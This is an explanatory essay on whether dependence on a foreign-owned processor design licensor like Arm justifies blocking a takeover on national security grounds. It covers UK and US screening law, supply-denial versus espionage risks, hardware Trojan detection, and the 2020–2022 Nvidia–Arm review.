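# When dependence on a foreign-owned chip designer is a national security reason to block a takeover

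## What chip design licensors sell and how governments review their sale

Most companies that sell processors start from designs that belong to a licensor, a company that sells the right to use its work, usually for a fee plus a royalty on each chip. The best-known licensor is Arm, a British company. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined Arm's business in detail. Its report, *NVIDIA* (2021), repeats Arm's estimate that 70% of the world's population uses technology based on Arm's designs.

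Governments review sales of chip design licensors to foreign buyers, traditionally because they fear espionage and leaks of military technology. Dependence on a single supplier raises a different concern. A buyer with no interest in spying might still delay, refuse or put conditions on designs that a country's industry and armed forces cannot do without. People who work on these reviews disagree about whether this dependence is enough to justify blocking a sale, is really a matter for competition law, or is dangerous only when the buyer answers to an unfriendly government. The question became pressing in 2020, when the American chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from its Japanese owner SoftBank, and was still unresolved when Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022.

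### From instruction set to phone

The design of the main chip in an Android phone begins with an instruction set (in full, an instruction set architecture), the list of commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another part of the program if a result is zero. The instruction set is only a specification and contains no circuits.

Arm's engineers then produce a core design, a complete description of circuits that carry out those commands at a given speed and power consumption. Arm delivers the design to customers as files. Qualcomm, an American chip company, takes several cores, adds a graphics processor, a modem and other parts, and lays everything out on one piece of silicon, called a system-on-chip. It sends the layout to a foundry, a company such as Taiwan's TSMC that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Qualcomm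 sells the finished chips to a device maker such as Samsung, which builds the phone.

Arm's processor designs are used in phones, and the CMA also found them in data-centre servers, cars, games consoles and internet-connected equipment. It put Arm's share of supply at close to 100% for one product, the network cards that move data around data centres. Customers told the regulator that they valued Arm partly because it sold only designs and so had no chips of its own to favour over theirs.

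Arm supplies Qualcomm with very little that is physical. A hostile owner of Arm could withhold the next design, engineering support or fixes for faults, rather than hold up a shipment at a port as an oil exporter might. Depending on the contract, it might also be able to withdraw the customer's legal permission to keep using designs it already has.

### Licences, royalties and the pull of software

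Licensors sell two main kinds of licence. An implementation licence lets the customer build the licensor's own core designs into its chips. The customer can choose options, such as how much fast memory sits beside the core, but does not redesign the core. An architecture licence lets the customer design its own processor for the licensor's instruction set. That takes a large and expensive engineering team, so few companies want this kind of licence. Apple and Qualcomm are the familiar examples. Qualcomm uses Arm's cores in some phone chips and its own in others.

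A company with an architecture licence depends less on Arm than one that needs a new Arm core every year or two. It still depends on Arm because its processors must follow Arm's instruction set, which requires Arm's permission.

The customer normally pays an upfront fee for access and then a royalty on every chip it sells. In an invented example, a 2% royalty on a $50 chip earns the licensor $1 per chip, or $100 million if the chip goes into 100 million phones. Real rates vary by contract and are mostly secret. Royalties arrive late, since a customer may take two or three years to turn a core design into a product and then sell it for several more. A licensor's income today therefore comes largely from decisions that its customers made years ago and cannot quickly undo.

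Software also makes it hard for customers to switch instruction sets. A tool called a compiler translates the code programmers write into the numbered commands of one particular instruction set. A program compiled for Arm will not run directly on a processor with a different instruction set. Someone has to compile it again, which requires the original code and a good deal of testing, or run it through translation software, which usually makes it slower. Operating systems and the code that controls hardware take more work to convert. In a paper for the CMA, Arm and Nvidia used "ecosystem" to mean everything that relies on an instruction set, from chip makers and programming tools to the people who use the devices. The CMA counted the strength of Arm's ecosystem among the reasons customers would struggle to leave.

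x86 is one of the main alternatives to Arm's instruction set, and most desktop computers and servers use it. Intel and AMD use x86 in chips they make and sell themselves. Unlike Arm, they do not generally license their instruction set to others, so a company that wants to design its own processor cannot simply switch to x86.

RISC-V is an open standard instruction set that anyone may use for free, although many users buy core designs for it from commercial suppliers. In 2021, more than five years ago, the CMA considered RISC-V a weak constraint on Arm.

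### Britain's two routes

Britain reviewed Nvidia's bid for Arm under the Enterprise Act 2002, which is mainly a competition statute. In an ordinary merger, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decides alone. It first assesses whether there is a realistic prospect that the merger would substantially lessen competition. If there is, and the companies offer no adequate remedy, the CMA opens an in-depth second phase.

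A minister can change this by issuing a public interest intervention notice, which names some interest besides competition that the merger may affect. The case then runs as follows:

- The CMA reports to the minister by a set date. It gives its own findings on competition and summarises what outsiders have told it about the public interest.
- The minister decides whether to refer the merger to a second phase. The minister must accept the CMA's competition findings but makes up his or her own mind about the public interest.
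- In the second phase a CMA inquiry group investigates both subjects and reports again, and the minister decides whether to clear the merger, attach conditions or prohibit it.

The UK review of Nvidia's bid for Arm was slow. According to the CMA's *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry* timetable, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport issued a notice on national security grounds on 19 April 2021, received the first report on 20 July and ordered the second phase on 16 November, citing both competition and security. The inquiry group had until 2 May 2022, but Nvidia withdrew before the group reached any conclusions.

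The CMA devoted more than eighty pages of its first report to competition and about four to the public interest, because under the procedure it had to judge the competition issues itself but only pass on other people's views on the public interest. As a result, the report contains a reasoned case against the bid on competition grounds and nothing comparable on security.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 removed security cases from this procedure from 4 January 2022, though the Nvidia inquiry, already under way, continued under it. Ministers still use intervention notices for other purposes, and the UK government (2026) issued one on media plurality over the Daily Mail group's purchase of the Telegraph. In October 2026 the responsible minister, Lisa Nandy, issued another over BT's purchase of the insolvent telecoms company TalkTalk. Young (2026), in *Nandy intervenes in BT's TalkTalk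 deal, citing risk to life*, attributed the notice to fears that a sudden loss of phone and broadband service would endanger hospitals, emergency calls and vulnerable customers. BT is British and was keeping the service running, so the case is no precedent for blocking a foreign takeover, but it does show a minister treating continuity of supply as a public interest in its own right.

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister in the Cabinet Office makes the security decision, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews competition separately. Buyers must notify the government before acquiring a large enough stake in a company in a listed sector. *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, lists the thresholds as more than 25%, more than 50%, and 75% or more of the shares or votes, or the power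 to pass or block the company's resolutions. A deal that needed approval and went ahead without it has no legal effect.

Officials have 30 working days to screen a notification. The minister then lets the deal proceed or "calls it in" for a full assessment, which can take another 30 working days, plus an extension of up to 45. The minister can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, including purchases of assets such as patents and designs. This matters for a company like Arm because a buyer might want only its intellectual property. After the assessment, the government can impose conditions, block the deal or unwind one that has already happened, according to Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act*.

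### How British law describes a processor design

The list of sectors is in a set of regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), and Schedule 6, "Computing hardware", could hardly fit Arm better. It covers "the ownership, creation, supply or exploitation of intellectual property" relating to any of these:

- computer processing units, a term that includes ordinary processors, graphics processors, microcontrollers, systems-on-chip and specialist AI chips;
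- "architectural, logical or physical designs for such units";
- "the instruction set architecture for such units";
- low-level code that can control how the units operate;
- memory chips.

The list therefore covers instruction sets and core designs separately, so a company that owned an instruction set but sold no cores would still fall within it. Making or packaging processors is another entry. The one territorial limit, in regulation 2 of the same regulations, is that the company must carry on the listed activity in the United Kingdom, as Arm does.

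In March 2026 the UK government announced in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026) that it would move computing hardware into a new schedule on semiconductors and add advanced packaging, advanced chip designs and the wider process of designing processors and memory. Some companies and lawyers had asked for a narrower list that left out mature technology. Ministers refused, saying that semiconductors have military as well as civilian uses and are "foundational for a range of other critical technologies". The change needs secondary legislation, and RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from a London defence institute, described it as still pending as of 28 September 2026.

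Inclusion on the list means only that the government wants to review such deals. The regulations do not specify what harm the review is meant to prevent, and the Act does not define "national security". The law firm Bristows, in *The NSI Act and the computing hardware sector*, took the purpose to be keeping hostile actors away from products they could use to cause harm or search for weaknesses, which is close to the traditional fear of espionage and tampering. The government's word "foundational" suggests a different concern, about how much depends on these products. RUSI lists "disruption or dependency affecting critical infrastructure" as one of three broad harms that the government has repeatedly tried to manage under the Act, alongside damage to defence capabilities and supply chains and the transfer of capabilities to an adversary. On that reading, dependence is already a recognised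 ground for review, but it remains an open question whether dependence alone can justify a prohibition.

Prohibitions are rare. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reported that 95.6% of the notifications reviewed in the latest year went through without further action. RUSI notes that only one of that year's nine final orders prohibited a deal, which had Chinese backing. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Acquirers with British links featured in 52% of the cases called in, those with Chinese links in 30% and those with American links in 23%, with some cases counted more than once.

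### The United States

The American system applies only to foreign buyers. It relies mainly on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which is chaired by the Treasury and includes nine Cabinet members and some others. President Ford set it up in 1975 amid worry about investment by oil-exporting countries. One aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, was to dissuade Congress from passing tougher restrictions. Congress put the review process into law in 1988 and gave the President power to prohibit a purchase. In 2018 it extended the committee's reach to some non-controlling investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to certain property near military sites.

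Many companies file voluntarily, because a deal that CFIUS has cleared is normally safe from later challenge. Some deals involving critical technology or foreign governments require a filing. After receiving a full notice, the committee has 45 days to review the deal and can take another 45 to investigate it, with a short extension in unusual cases. It can clear the deal or set conditions, which it usually negotiates with the companies. Only the President can prohibit a deal, and he has 15 days to decide after the committee refers it to him.

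To block a takeover, the President must make two findings. The first is that there is credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security. This evidence can concern what the buyer would be able and inclined to do later, so the President need not show that it has done anything wrong. The second is that no other law gives adequate authority to deal with the threat. Someone who thinks dependence belongs to competition law could argue that antitrust law gives that authority, but the President decides whether it is adequate.

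As of February 2020, the Congressional Research Service counted only five blocked investments in the committee's history, and more have followed. Two of the five targets were chip companies. A Chinese investment firm tried to buy Lattice Semiconductor in 2017, and Broadcom tried to buy its rival Qualcomm in 2018. The count understates the committee's influence because companies often withdraw once they learn that a block is likely.

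CFIUS can also review purchases of companies based abroad if they have business in the United States. In 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese purchase of Aixtron, a German company with American assets. A non-American buyer of Arm could face a CFIUS review for the same reason, because Arm has large American operations. Nvidia did not face one because it is American, but the Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust agency, opposed its bid.

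Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has ever fully defined national security, but Congress has given the President a list of factors to consider. Some concern supply more than secrets: the domestic production that defence requires, and American industry's capacity to provide the products, technology and materials to meet that need.

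## How dependence differs from espionage as a security risk

The factors that Congress gave the President mix worries about supply with worries about secrets. Theodore Moran (2009), in *Foreign Acquisitions and National Security*, separated them. A fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, he argued that a foreign takeover can harm a country's security in three ways:

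- Denial of supply: the country comes to depend on a foreign-controlled supplier of something crucial, and that supplier might delay it, refuse it or attach conditions.
- Leakage of technology: the buyer gains expertise that it, or its government, could use against the country's interests.
- Infiltration, surveillance or sabotage: the purchase gives someone a way into goods or services that the country cannot do without.

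The owner of a processor licensor could stop releasing new cores, pass unreleased designs to its own country's weapons makers, or hide a weakness in a core. Spying and sabotage depend on secrecy, and a customer that finds the weakness can repair it or stop using the core. If the owner withholds new cores, the customer notices at once but still needs a replacement. The owner can even gain without withholding anything, if the threat alone persuades a customer or a government to give way.

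### When dependence becomes a threat

Many products are crucial to an economy, but Moran did not think foreign ownership of their makers was usually dangerous. A supplier can credibly threaten to withhold a product only if few companies sell it, close substitutes are scarce and switching is expensive. He gave the example of Evraz, a Russian company whose controlling owner had close ties to the Kremlin, which set out to buy Oregon Steel. America needed steel, which goes into more than 4,000 kinds of military equipment, but American buyers could have gone elsewhere. The four largest exporting countries accounted for no more than 40% of world trade in steel, and some thirty countries exported over five million tonnes a year.

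A critical product is therefore necessary but not sufficient to justify a block. Moran also assessed alternatives across the world market, so selling the last domestic producer to a foreign buyer need not matter if foreign suppliers compete with one another. He suggested judging market concentration with the measures that competition authorities use.

Moran's example of a justified worry comes from the chip industry. In 1989 Japan's Nikon proposed to buy the part of the American company Perkin-Elmer that made steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Nikon already had about half of the world market for such equipment, and Canon, also Japanese, had another fifth. The purchase would have given Nikon a near-monopoly, and Moran thought American officials had good reason to fear that the Japanese government might exploit it, although Japan was an ally.

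Evidence that Japanese companies behaved this way was mixed. American chip makers told a Senate hearing that Japanese suppliers were holding back their best equipment, but in 1991 congressional auditors found no convincing support for the claim. However, Japan's trade ministry, under pressure from Socialist members of parliament, had forced Dexel, an American subsidiary of the Japanese company Kyocera, to withhold advanced ceramics from the Tomahawk cruise missile programme. In that case, a company from a friendly country denied supplies without any espionage.

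Moran considered such cases rare. *Three Threats* (2009), his book on the American review process, concludes that the vast majority of foreign acquisitions pose no credible threat of any of the three kinds. During the 1991 Gulf War, American companies asked the Commerce Department 91 times for help in speeding up military deliveries. Only five of these requests involved foreign suppliers, and auditors found no sign that those suppliers or their governments had failed to cooperate. But five requests during a war that had wide international support are weak evidence of what would happen if a supplier's government opposed the war.

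Moran also allowed an exception where the dependence is real but the alternative is worse. Silicon Valley Group, an American maker of chip equipment, was struggling when the Dutch company ASML offered to buy it in 2000. The United States could accept a near-monopoly in foreign hands or rely on a weaker domestic producer that might fail. The chief executive of Intel, which had an interest in good equipment, urged approval. Under Moran's test, a government should allow such a sale if the company has no other way to stay competitive.

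Having many alternative suppliers does much less to prevent spying than to prevent denial of supply. Moran imagined a foreign company buying the firm that protects the computer networks of important ministries. Even if dozens of rival firms existed, the new owner could still spy on any ministry that remained a customer. He proposed moving the ministries to another provider, which might make blocking the sale unnecessary. Whether the armed forces are direct customers also matters more for spying than for denial, because losing one supplier does little harm if they can easily buy elsewhere.

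### What American reviewers have to show

On 29 July 2026 the US Treasury published a risk matrix listing the dangers that CFIUS most often identifies in foreign purchases. Specialists already knew its contents, according to *Risky Business* (2026), a client note by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The matrix has eight categories: critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. The risk that an owner limits or alters supply to sensitive buyers has its own category, supply assurance, so American reviewers treat dependence as a security risk distinct from espionage.

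CFIUS assesses threat, vulnerability and consequence in every category. It defines threat as a function of the foreign buyer's "intent and capability" to take action that impairs American security. Vulnerability is how far the nature of the American business exposes the country to such harm, and consequence is the harm that could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited that vulnerability. A hostile intelligence service buying a maker of garden furniture would pose a threat but find hardly any vulnerability to exploit, while the sale of the only maker of a missile part would involve a vulnerability even if the buyer were a harmless pension fund that posed hardly any threat.

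Three of the eight categories matter most for a processor licensor. In outline, CFIUS describes them like this:

| Category | What the buyer might do | Why the company is a weak point | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply assurance | Limit or alter present or future supply to the government or other sensitive buyers | Critical security missions need its products or services | Those missions lose access, or get worse access |
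| Product integrity | Alter or degrade the product or the way the company makes it | Critical security missions need its products | The products work badly or become unusable |
| Technology transfer | Allow unauthorised transfer or use of sensitive technology or know-how | It owns or develops such technology, including technology with military uses | Hostile foreigners obtain or use it |

Supply assurance corresponds to what Moran calls denial, and technology transfer to what he calls leakage. Product integrity overlaps with sabotage but also covers ordinary declines in quality. A hidden channel for spying would also raise cybersecurity and information security concerns. The committee's description of supply assurance is narrower than Moran's denial, because he was concerned with the whole economy, not only government and other sensitive buyers. The description also does not mention substitutes,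 although a reviewer could hardly judge the consequences of losing a supplier without considering them.

Anyone who buys a licensor acquires most of the capability to cut off supply, since the owner decides what its engineers design and whom they support. Intent is harder to establish, because many buyers want only to make money. But as an alternative to intent and capability, CFIUS includes in each category the possibility that the buyer might "take actions that could result in" the harm. On that wording, a company that planned to drop an unprofitable core could pose a threat to supply even if it had no intention of harming the armed forces.

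It is uncertain how much the extra words in the matrix matter. The committee's staff wrote the matrix for information only, with a disclaimer that it is not legal advice or a final position, so it cannot widen the definition in the regulations. Confidentiality rules also stop officials from discussing individual reviews, so it is hard to know whether the committee has ever demanded concessions from a well-meaning buyer on this ground.

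The credible evidence that the law requires must also concern a risk that comes from the deal itself. *Investment Screening in the Shadow of Weaponized Interdependence* (Bauerle Danzman, 2021), a study of how states exploit their position in global networks, distinguished "choking power", the ability to cut others off, from "panopticon power", the ability to watch them. A purchase that gave a rival either power could count as a security risk. A general wish to keep critical infrastructure out of foreign hands as a precaution would not be enough to prohibit a deal. But Bauerle Danzman had in mind buyers with ties to adversarial governments, which leaves open what the committee should do about a buyer like Nikon.

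### A hypothetical takeover

Calder is an imaginary American company that licenses processor cores and its own instruction set. Two defence contractors build its smallest core into encrypted radios, and a third company designs its own processors under an architecture licence. Brandt, an imaginary chip maker from an allied country, offers to buy Calder because it wants the data-centre cores. Nobody has accused Brandt of spying. Its business plan is to stop developing the small core, which earns little, and move most of Calder's engineers to Brandt's headquarters.

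The business plan would be the main evidence on supply assurance because it shows an intention to end future supply to sensitive buyers, though no wish to harm anyone. The committee would still have to find out how much the loss mattered. It could ask the contractors whether their licences let them keep building the existing core, how long the radios must stay in production, and how long a redesign around another company's core would take. The concern would fail Moran's test if the redesign took a year and several suitable cores were on sale, but it would be serious if the redesign took six years and every new radio needed fresh approval to carry secrets.

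CFIUS gives one list of sample remedies for all eight categories, so a reviewer must decide which remedies fit the risk. To address a supply risk, Brandt could promise to provide and support the core for a set period and to give notice before any change. The committee also accepts "orderly replacement" as an aim, so Brandt might instead pay for the contractors to move to another core.

To assess product integrity, the committee would look for signs that Brandt might tamper with the core or let its quality fall. Intelligence that Brandt's government had used the company to plant weaknesses in other products would be strong evidence of a tampering risk. The plan to move the engineers would be weak evidence of that risk, but it is relevant to quality because experienced testers may resign rather than emigrate. Suitable remedies would be a requirement to keep Calder's existing design and development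 processes, regular source code reviews, and outside audits. A promise of continued supply would not help, because Brandt could honor the promise while delivering a compromised or poor core.

Evidence on technology transfer would concern what Calder knows that Brandt could not learn elsewhere. Customers in many countries already have Calder's ordinary cores, so little about them could still leak. But the methods its engineers developed to protect the radios' encryption keys might not be available elsewhere. Moran's model case was the 1992 attempt by Thomson-CSF, a majority state-owned French company, to buy the missile business of the American company LTV. Thomson could have obtained most of LTV's capabilities from others, but three products had few or no substitutes, and a fourth contained classified technology at least a generation ahead of its rivals. France was an ally, but Thomson had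 sold military equipment to Libya and Iraq.

For Calder, the committee could require Brandt to keep the sensitive work separate from the rest of the business and restrict who may see it. It would first have to consider whether export controls, the government's restrictions on supplying certain technology to certain foreign buyers, already protected the encryption methods adequately.

The concern about supply is the best supported by evidence, even though Brandt means no harm. A review of spying risks alone would probably have led to approval of the sale without conditions, and the contractors would have learned that the small core was being discontinued only when Brandt announced it.

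### What an owner could do by tampering

Licensors usually describe a core in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit does with its data on each clock tick. The customer's software turns this code into a network of logic gates, which the customer's engineers then arrange on the chip. If a licensor's owner wanted to tamper with a core, it would most likely do so in the RTL.

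Engineers call a malicious change of this kind a hardware Trojan. It typically has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a rare condition, such as an unusual input. The payload is the harm that follows, which might be switching off a protection, leaking a key or stopping the processor. Until the trigger occurs, the core behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

*DoD Microelectronics* (2024), guidance for defence projects from the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, explains how to guard against tampering in designs from outside suppliers. It covers only the lowest of three levels of protection for chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture, but the same reasoning applies to other licensed cores. Under the guidance, projects should buy from authorised suppliers and accept only human-readable source code. They should check the code's cryptographic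 hash, a digital fingerprint, against one the supplier has signed, store the code so that they can detect later changes, and then examine it for malicious functions.

The fingerprint can reveal that somebody changed the code on its way to the customer, but not that the licensor changed it, because the licensor would sign the altered version. Customers therefore have to rely on reading and testing the code to protect themselves against a hostile owner. In August 2026, the NSA extended its guidance to custom chips with a catalogue of threats that lists designs from outside suppliers as one of 18 categories of possible compromise, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

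How much of a core's code a customer can read depends on the licence. Arm lets anyone download two of its small cores, the Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3, free for evaluation, but the code is obfuscated, which means it works but is deliberately hard to understand. The next tier of Arm's academic programme gives researchers the full RTL for both cores and for the larger Cortex-A5. Customers may also need permission to inspect the code. *NSA DoD Microelectronics Third Party IP Review Process for Level of Assurance*, a summary of the agency's separate guide to such reviews, makes the reviewer responsible for obtaining any rights the inspection requires. If a new owner stopped granting those rights, tampering would be easier to hide, and customers should treat the change as a warning.

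Even with access to the code, finding a small malicious change in a large design is difficult. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) tested detection tools on circuits of realistic size, which can have millions of internal connections. They automatically inserted patterns resembling Trojans, or malicious changes, without altering the circuits' visible behavior. The leading machine-learning detectors they tested failed to find them. Researchers usually test such tools on much smaller, hand-made circuits, so good results there may not carry over to a phone chip. However, the detectors worked from networks of logic gates, and a skilled person with the more readable design code (RTL) might do better.

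Another approach is to detect a Trojan when it activates. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) describes a checking module that uses error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that a circuit can detect unexpected changes. On a test system with a RISC-V processor, the module detected every Trojan activation without false alarms. It added less than 1% to the logic and did not slow the processor. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one system, and a customer has to build the module into its own chip to be protected.

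An owner that wanted to plant a Trojan would face other obstacles. Because customers such as Qualcomm design the final chip, the owner may not know where the chip will store secrets or how an attacker could reach the trigger. The owner cannot alter chips that customers have already made, and it can change code they already hold only if they choose to install an update it offers. A Trojan in a standard core would spread to customers in many countries, and if any of them found it, the owner could lose its whole business. Sending an altered core to a single customer would limit the damage, but customers might discover the change by comparing copies.

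These obstacles shrink when the licensor sells finished chips. Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, reported that Arm was preparing to ship its first in-house data-centre processor, the Arm AGI CPU, by the end of 2026. heise online's *ARM* adds that Arm expects data centres to become its largest business soon, with the new processor driving the growth. Arm controls the complete design of this chip, and the buyer receives no RTL to inspect. A hostile owner would therefore have considerably more scope for espionage through this chip than through a core that Qualcomm builds into a chip of its own.

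Companies with architecture licences are much less exposed to tampering, because their own engineers write the RTL and the instruction set has no circuits in which to hide a Trojan. They could still import a Trojan in another licensed part of the chip. The difference between tampering and dependence is clearest for these companies, since they still need the licensor's permission to use the instruction set.

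### Insecurity without tampering

A foreign owner can make a licensed design less secure without altering it. The licensor's engineers keep records of faults they have found but not yet fixed. If the owner showed those records to its country's intelligence service, they could help the service break into customers' products without planting anything. Moran treated this knowledge of a system's weak points, which even its users may not know about, as a special case of infiltration. Inspecting the code for malicious changes would not reveal that the records had been shared.

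A careless owner can cause similar trouble. In 2005 the Dubai company DP World sought to buy P&O, a British company with terminals at six American ports. According to Moran, part of the concern was that the new owner might be "less than vigilant" and let hostile groups infiltrate the ports. CFIUS approved the purchase after DP World promised to use American managers and cooperate with security officials, but anger in Congress led the company to withdraw. If a licensor's owner were careless, weak computer security might let another country steal or alter the licensor's designs. To judge that risk, reviewers need to know how well the buyer protects its own networks, which has little to do with its government's intentions.

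Neglect is harder still to classify. Suppose Brandt closes Calder's security testing team to save money, and researchers later find a flaw in the radios' core that lets one program read another's secrets. Spectre, a serious flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018, arose by accident from the way fast processors guess what they will have to do next. It affected Intel and AMD products and some Arm cores, and customers relied on Arm to tell them which cores had the flaw and how to protect them. If nobody at Calder is left to do that work, the radios become insecure because the contractors depend on Brandt, and any intelligence service can exploit the flaw, even one with no connection to Brandt.

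American defence officials already treat accidental flaws as a security matter. A 2018 presentation to NDIA, an American defence industry association, gave the Pentagon's definition of hardware assurance as confidence that chips work as intended and contain no known vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. In the CFIUS matrix, neglect would fit under product integrity, since closing the testing team could degrade the product. It would also fit under supply assurance if the contractors' licences entitled them to fixes as well as designs. If Brandt promised only to keep delivering the small core, it could comply by sending the same files every year. To protect the radios, the promise would also have to cover the engineers who find and repair the faults.

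## The case for blocking on dependence alone

The sale of Calder would worry a careful reviewer even though Brandt means no harm. Some critics of foreign takeovers go further and hold that a government may block the purchase of a chip design licensor because of dependence alone, without evidence that the buyer intends to spy, sabotage or cut anyone off. Nvidia's bid for Arm is the best real case for this view. Nvidia came from a close ally of Britain and had commercial reasons for wanting Arm, but British ministers still intervened on national security grounds, and their published reasons included no accusation of spying.

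### From announcement to abandonment

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) handled the case for the British government and published the main documents together as *Proposed acquisition of ARM Limited by NVIDIA Corporation* (2021). According to these documents, the deal was announced on 13 September 2020 and valued at about $40 billion.

Objections began within days. In a House of Commons debate on 21 September, one MP argued that the sale would in effect hand control of Arm to the American government, because Arm could become subject to CFIUS. On 8 October the chair of the BEIS Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinised the business department, asked ministers how American trade sanctions might affect Arm's ability to do business. Both were worried about what the American government might do with Arm, even if Nvidia behaved well.

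The government took seven months to intervene. On 19 April 2021 Oliver Dowden, then the minister in charge of DCMS, issued a public interest intervention notice. The only reason given in the *Intervention Notice given pursuant to Section 42 of The Enterprise Act 2002* (2021) is Dowden's belief that national security "is or may be" relevant to the deal. A DCMS press release, *Digital Secretary instructs CMA to look into NVIDIA's takeover of ARM*, added that semiconductors underpin Britain's critical infrastructure and are present in defence technology. In a letter to the business committee's chair that day, Dowden (2021) called Arm's technology "ubiquitous" and credited it with the design of more than 160 billion processors.

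The CMA then gave outsiders until 14 May, less than four weeks, to comment on national security. It delivered its report to the minister on 20 July. On 4 August the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave DCMS its advice. DCMS told the companies on 1 October that it was inclined to order a second phase, and Nadine Dorries, who had replaced Dowden, ordered it on 16 November.

In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block Nvidia's takeover of Arm over competition in chips for data centres and for driver assistance systems in cars. Holly Vedova, who ran the agency's competition bureau, said that the deal would distort Arm's incentives and let the combined company unfairly undermine Nvidia's rivals. The lawsuit is some evidence against the fear that Washington would welcome American control of Arm. But it is little evidence of what a president might do with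 Arm in a later trade dispute, because the FTC was enforcing antitrust law.

On 8 February 2022 NVIDIA and SoftBank (2022) ended the agreement, blaming "significant regulatory challenges". The CMA cancelled its inquiry the same day (*Cancellation of merger reference*, 2022), twelve weeks into an investigation due to last twenty-four. The FTC's trial, scheduled for August, never took place. The companies faced several regulators at once, and the American one had raised only competition concerns, so the deal's collapse is not evidence that the security argument would have succeeded.

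### The minister's reasons

The fullest official statement of that argument is the letter DCMS sent to the companies on the day of the referral, *Proposed acquisition of Arm Ltd by NVIDIA Corporation* (2021). It is only about four pages long, and roughly a third of it is about security.

The letter deals with competition first. Dorries had to accept the CMA's competition findings and treat any loss of competition as contrary to the public interest unless national security justified it. To apply that exception, she would have had to decide that Britain was safer with Nvidia owning Arm, and she did not think so. The competition findings were therefore enough to send the case to a second phase, whatever she thought about the security risks.

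On security, she had the NCSC's advice, information from other departments, and the views of a few outsiders. The companies had also met officials twice in July and written to DCMS three times, but their arguments did not persuade her to drop the issue.

Her central claim was that Arm's technology is so widely used that national security requires "the accessibility and reliability of Arm IP" (intellectual property, here the instruction set and the core designs). The designs are accessible if British users can obtain and use them, so a loss of access is the plainest form of supply dependence. A design is reliable if it works safely once they have it. Tampering could make a design unreliable, but so could ordinary neglect, as with Calder's small core.

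Ubiquity is an unusual basis for a security claim. Governments more often worry about a component because it is rare and sits inside something important, like the missile products in the Thomson-CSF case. In its press release, *Digital Secretary asks CMA to carry out further investigation into NVIDIA's takeover*, DCMS accepted that not every device with an Arm-based chip is critical in itself, but said the "security and resilience of the broader supply chain" matters to national security. Dorries (2021) put this more strongly in a letter to the business committee's chair, writing that Arm's ubiquity and its open approach to licensees made the resilience of Arm-based devices "uniquely important" to Britain. On this reasoning, a fault that nobody repairs in hundreds of millions of phones, routers and industrial controllers is a national problem, even though one unsupported thermostat is harmless.

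DCMS then listed five risks that the deal might create. In slightly plainer words than the original, they are:

- Weaker competition might make products less secure, because companies would have less incentive to innovate or because there would be less diversity.
- Market effects might harm the secure development of alternative instruction sets.
- Market effects might make the market less neutral and further weaken the commercial motive to put security first, so that security-critical markets lose priority.
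- Regulatory processes might change how Arm's subsidiaries are governed and raise doubts about the provenance, and therefore the security, of Arm's designs.
- Britain might lose some of its autonomy to develop, operate or support defence and security systems that use Arm's designs.

### Three risks that run through the market

The risks to product security, alternative instruction sets and neutrality all start with a change in the market. DCMS did not explain how any of them would happen, but the steps can be inferred.

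If Nvidia kept Arm's best cores for itself and two rival makers of data-centre processors left the market as a result, more of the country's servers would run on the same design, and an accidental flaw like Spectre would expose more of them at once. The surviving supplier would also have less reason to repair the flaw quickly, because its customers would have fewer alternatives. These harms to product security would occur only if Nvidia first weakened its rivals.

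The risk to alternative instruction sets is harder to interpret. DCMS may have feared that customers who distrusted Nvidia would rush to RISC-V before its security features had matured, or that a stronger Arm would leave RISC-V short of customers and money. The letter is consistent with both readings. When the CMA's inquiry group repeated the list in its *Issues statement* (2021) a month later, it left out the word "alternative", so the risk as worded there might include Arm's own instruction set.

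At the invented royalty of $1 per chip used earlier, Arm would earn $100 million from 100 million phones and $20,000 from an order of 20,000 encryption devices for the army. Even an independent Arm therefore has little commercial reason to look after the army's devices. DCMS seems to have recognised this, because it wrote that the deal might "further" weaken the motive to prioritise security. A neutral Arm does at least gain from serving every market, but an owner with its own chips to sell might direct Arm's engineers towards those chips. The smallest customers would probably lose attention first.

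These three risks would largely disappear if a competition regulator stopped the merger or found a way to keep Arm neutral. This weakens the case for blocking on dependence alone. The risks are good reasons for a competition regulator to take security into account, but weaker reasons for a separate power to block on security grounds.

### Provenance and defence autonomy

The provenance risk does not depend on harm to Nvidia's rivals. DCMS did not name the regulators or subsidiaries it had in mind, but an outsider had given the CMA a possible explanation. Regulators in several countries had to approve the deal, and one of them might demand, as a condition of approval, rights or some control over Arm's technology for its own government or for a public company. A third country could then have influence over part of the organisation that produced Britain's processor designs. A British customer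 receiving a new core would have to ask who had worked on it and under whose authority.

This is the closest the letter comes to the traditional fear of tampering, although Nvidia is not the party suspected. The risk is also an odd one for a reviewer to assess, because it depends on deals that other governments have not yet made. A minister could wait for those governments to decide before making her own decision, which is roughly what the outsider recommended.

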